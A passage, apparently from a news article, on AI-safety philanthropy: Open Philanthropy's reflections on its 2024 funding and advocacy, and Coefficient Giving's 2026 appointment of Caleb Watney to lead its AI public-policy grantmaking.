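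In his review of 2024, Berger also admitted that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand technical safety funding and to hire people for AI security. He made no similar admission about advocacy. Looking back at the backlash against AI regulation, he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in ways they could have avoided. His example was the original version of California's vetoed bill, which he said had mobilised thoughtful opponents. He also wondered whether the movement could have prepared better for such a hostile fight, which is closer to Green-Lowe's view.

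The most important change for AI policy probably came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving appointed Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy. He oversees US AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth and abundance. Muehlhauser, who helped recruit him, may still make some US grants, but the organisation hopes Watney will eventually handle them all.

Watney has the kind of background that Green-Lowe found lacking among grantmakers. His think tank, the Institute for Progress, tries to change policy in Washington. He previously worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. He should find it easier than most effective altruists to judge a conservative group's plan, or at least to know whom to ask.

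He is less of a break with the past in other ways. Open Philanthropy was an early supporter of his think tank, so it hired from among its own grantees. He is recruiting "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers, which suggests that he wants to help start new organisations and not just wait for applications. But he described philanthropy's potential role in AI policy as providing "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". Green-Lowe thought there were already enough policy ideas, and critics quoted in Politico had objected to the people involved.
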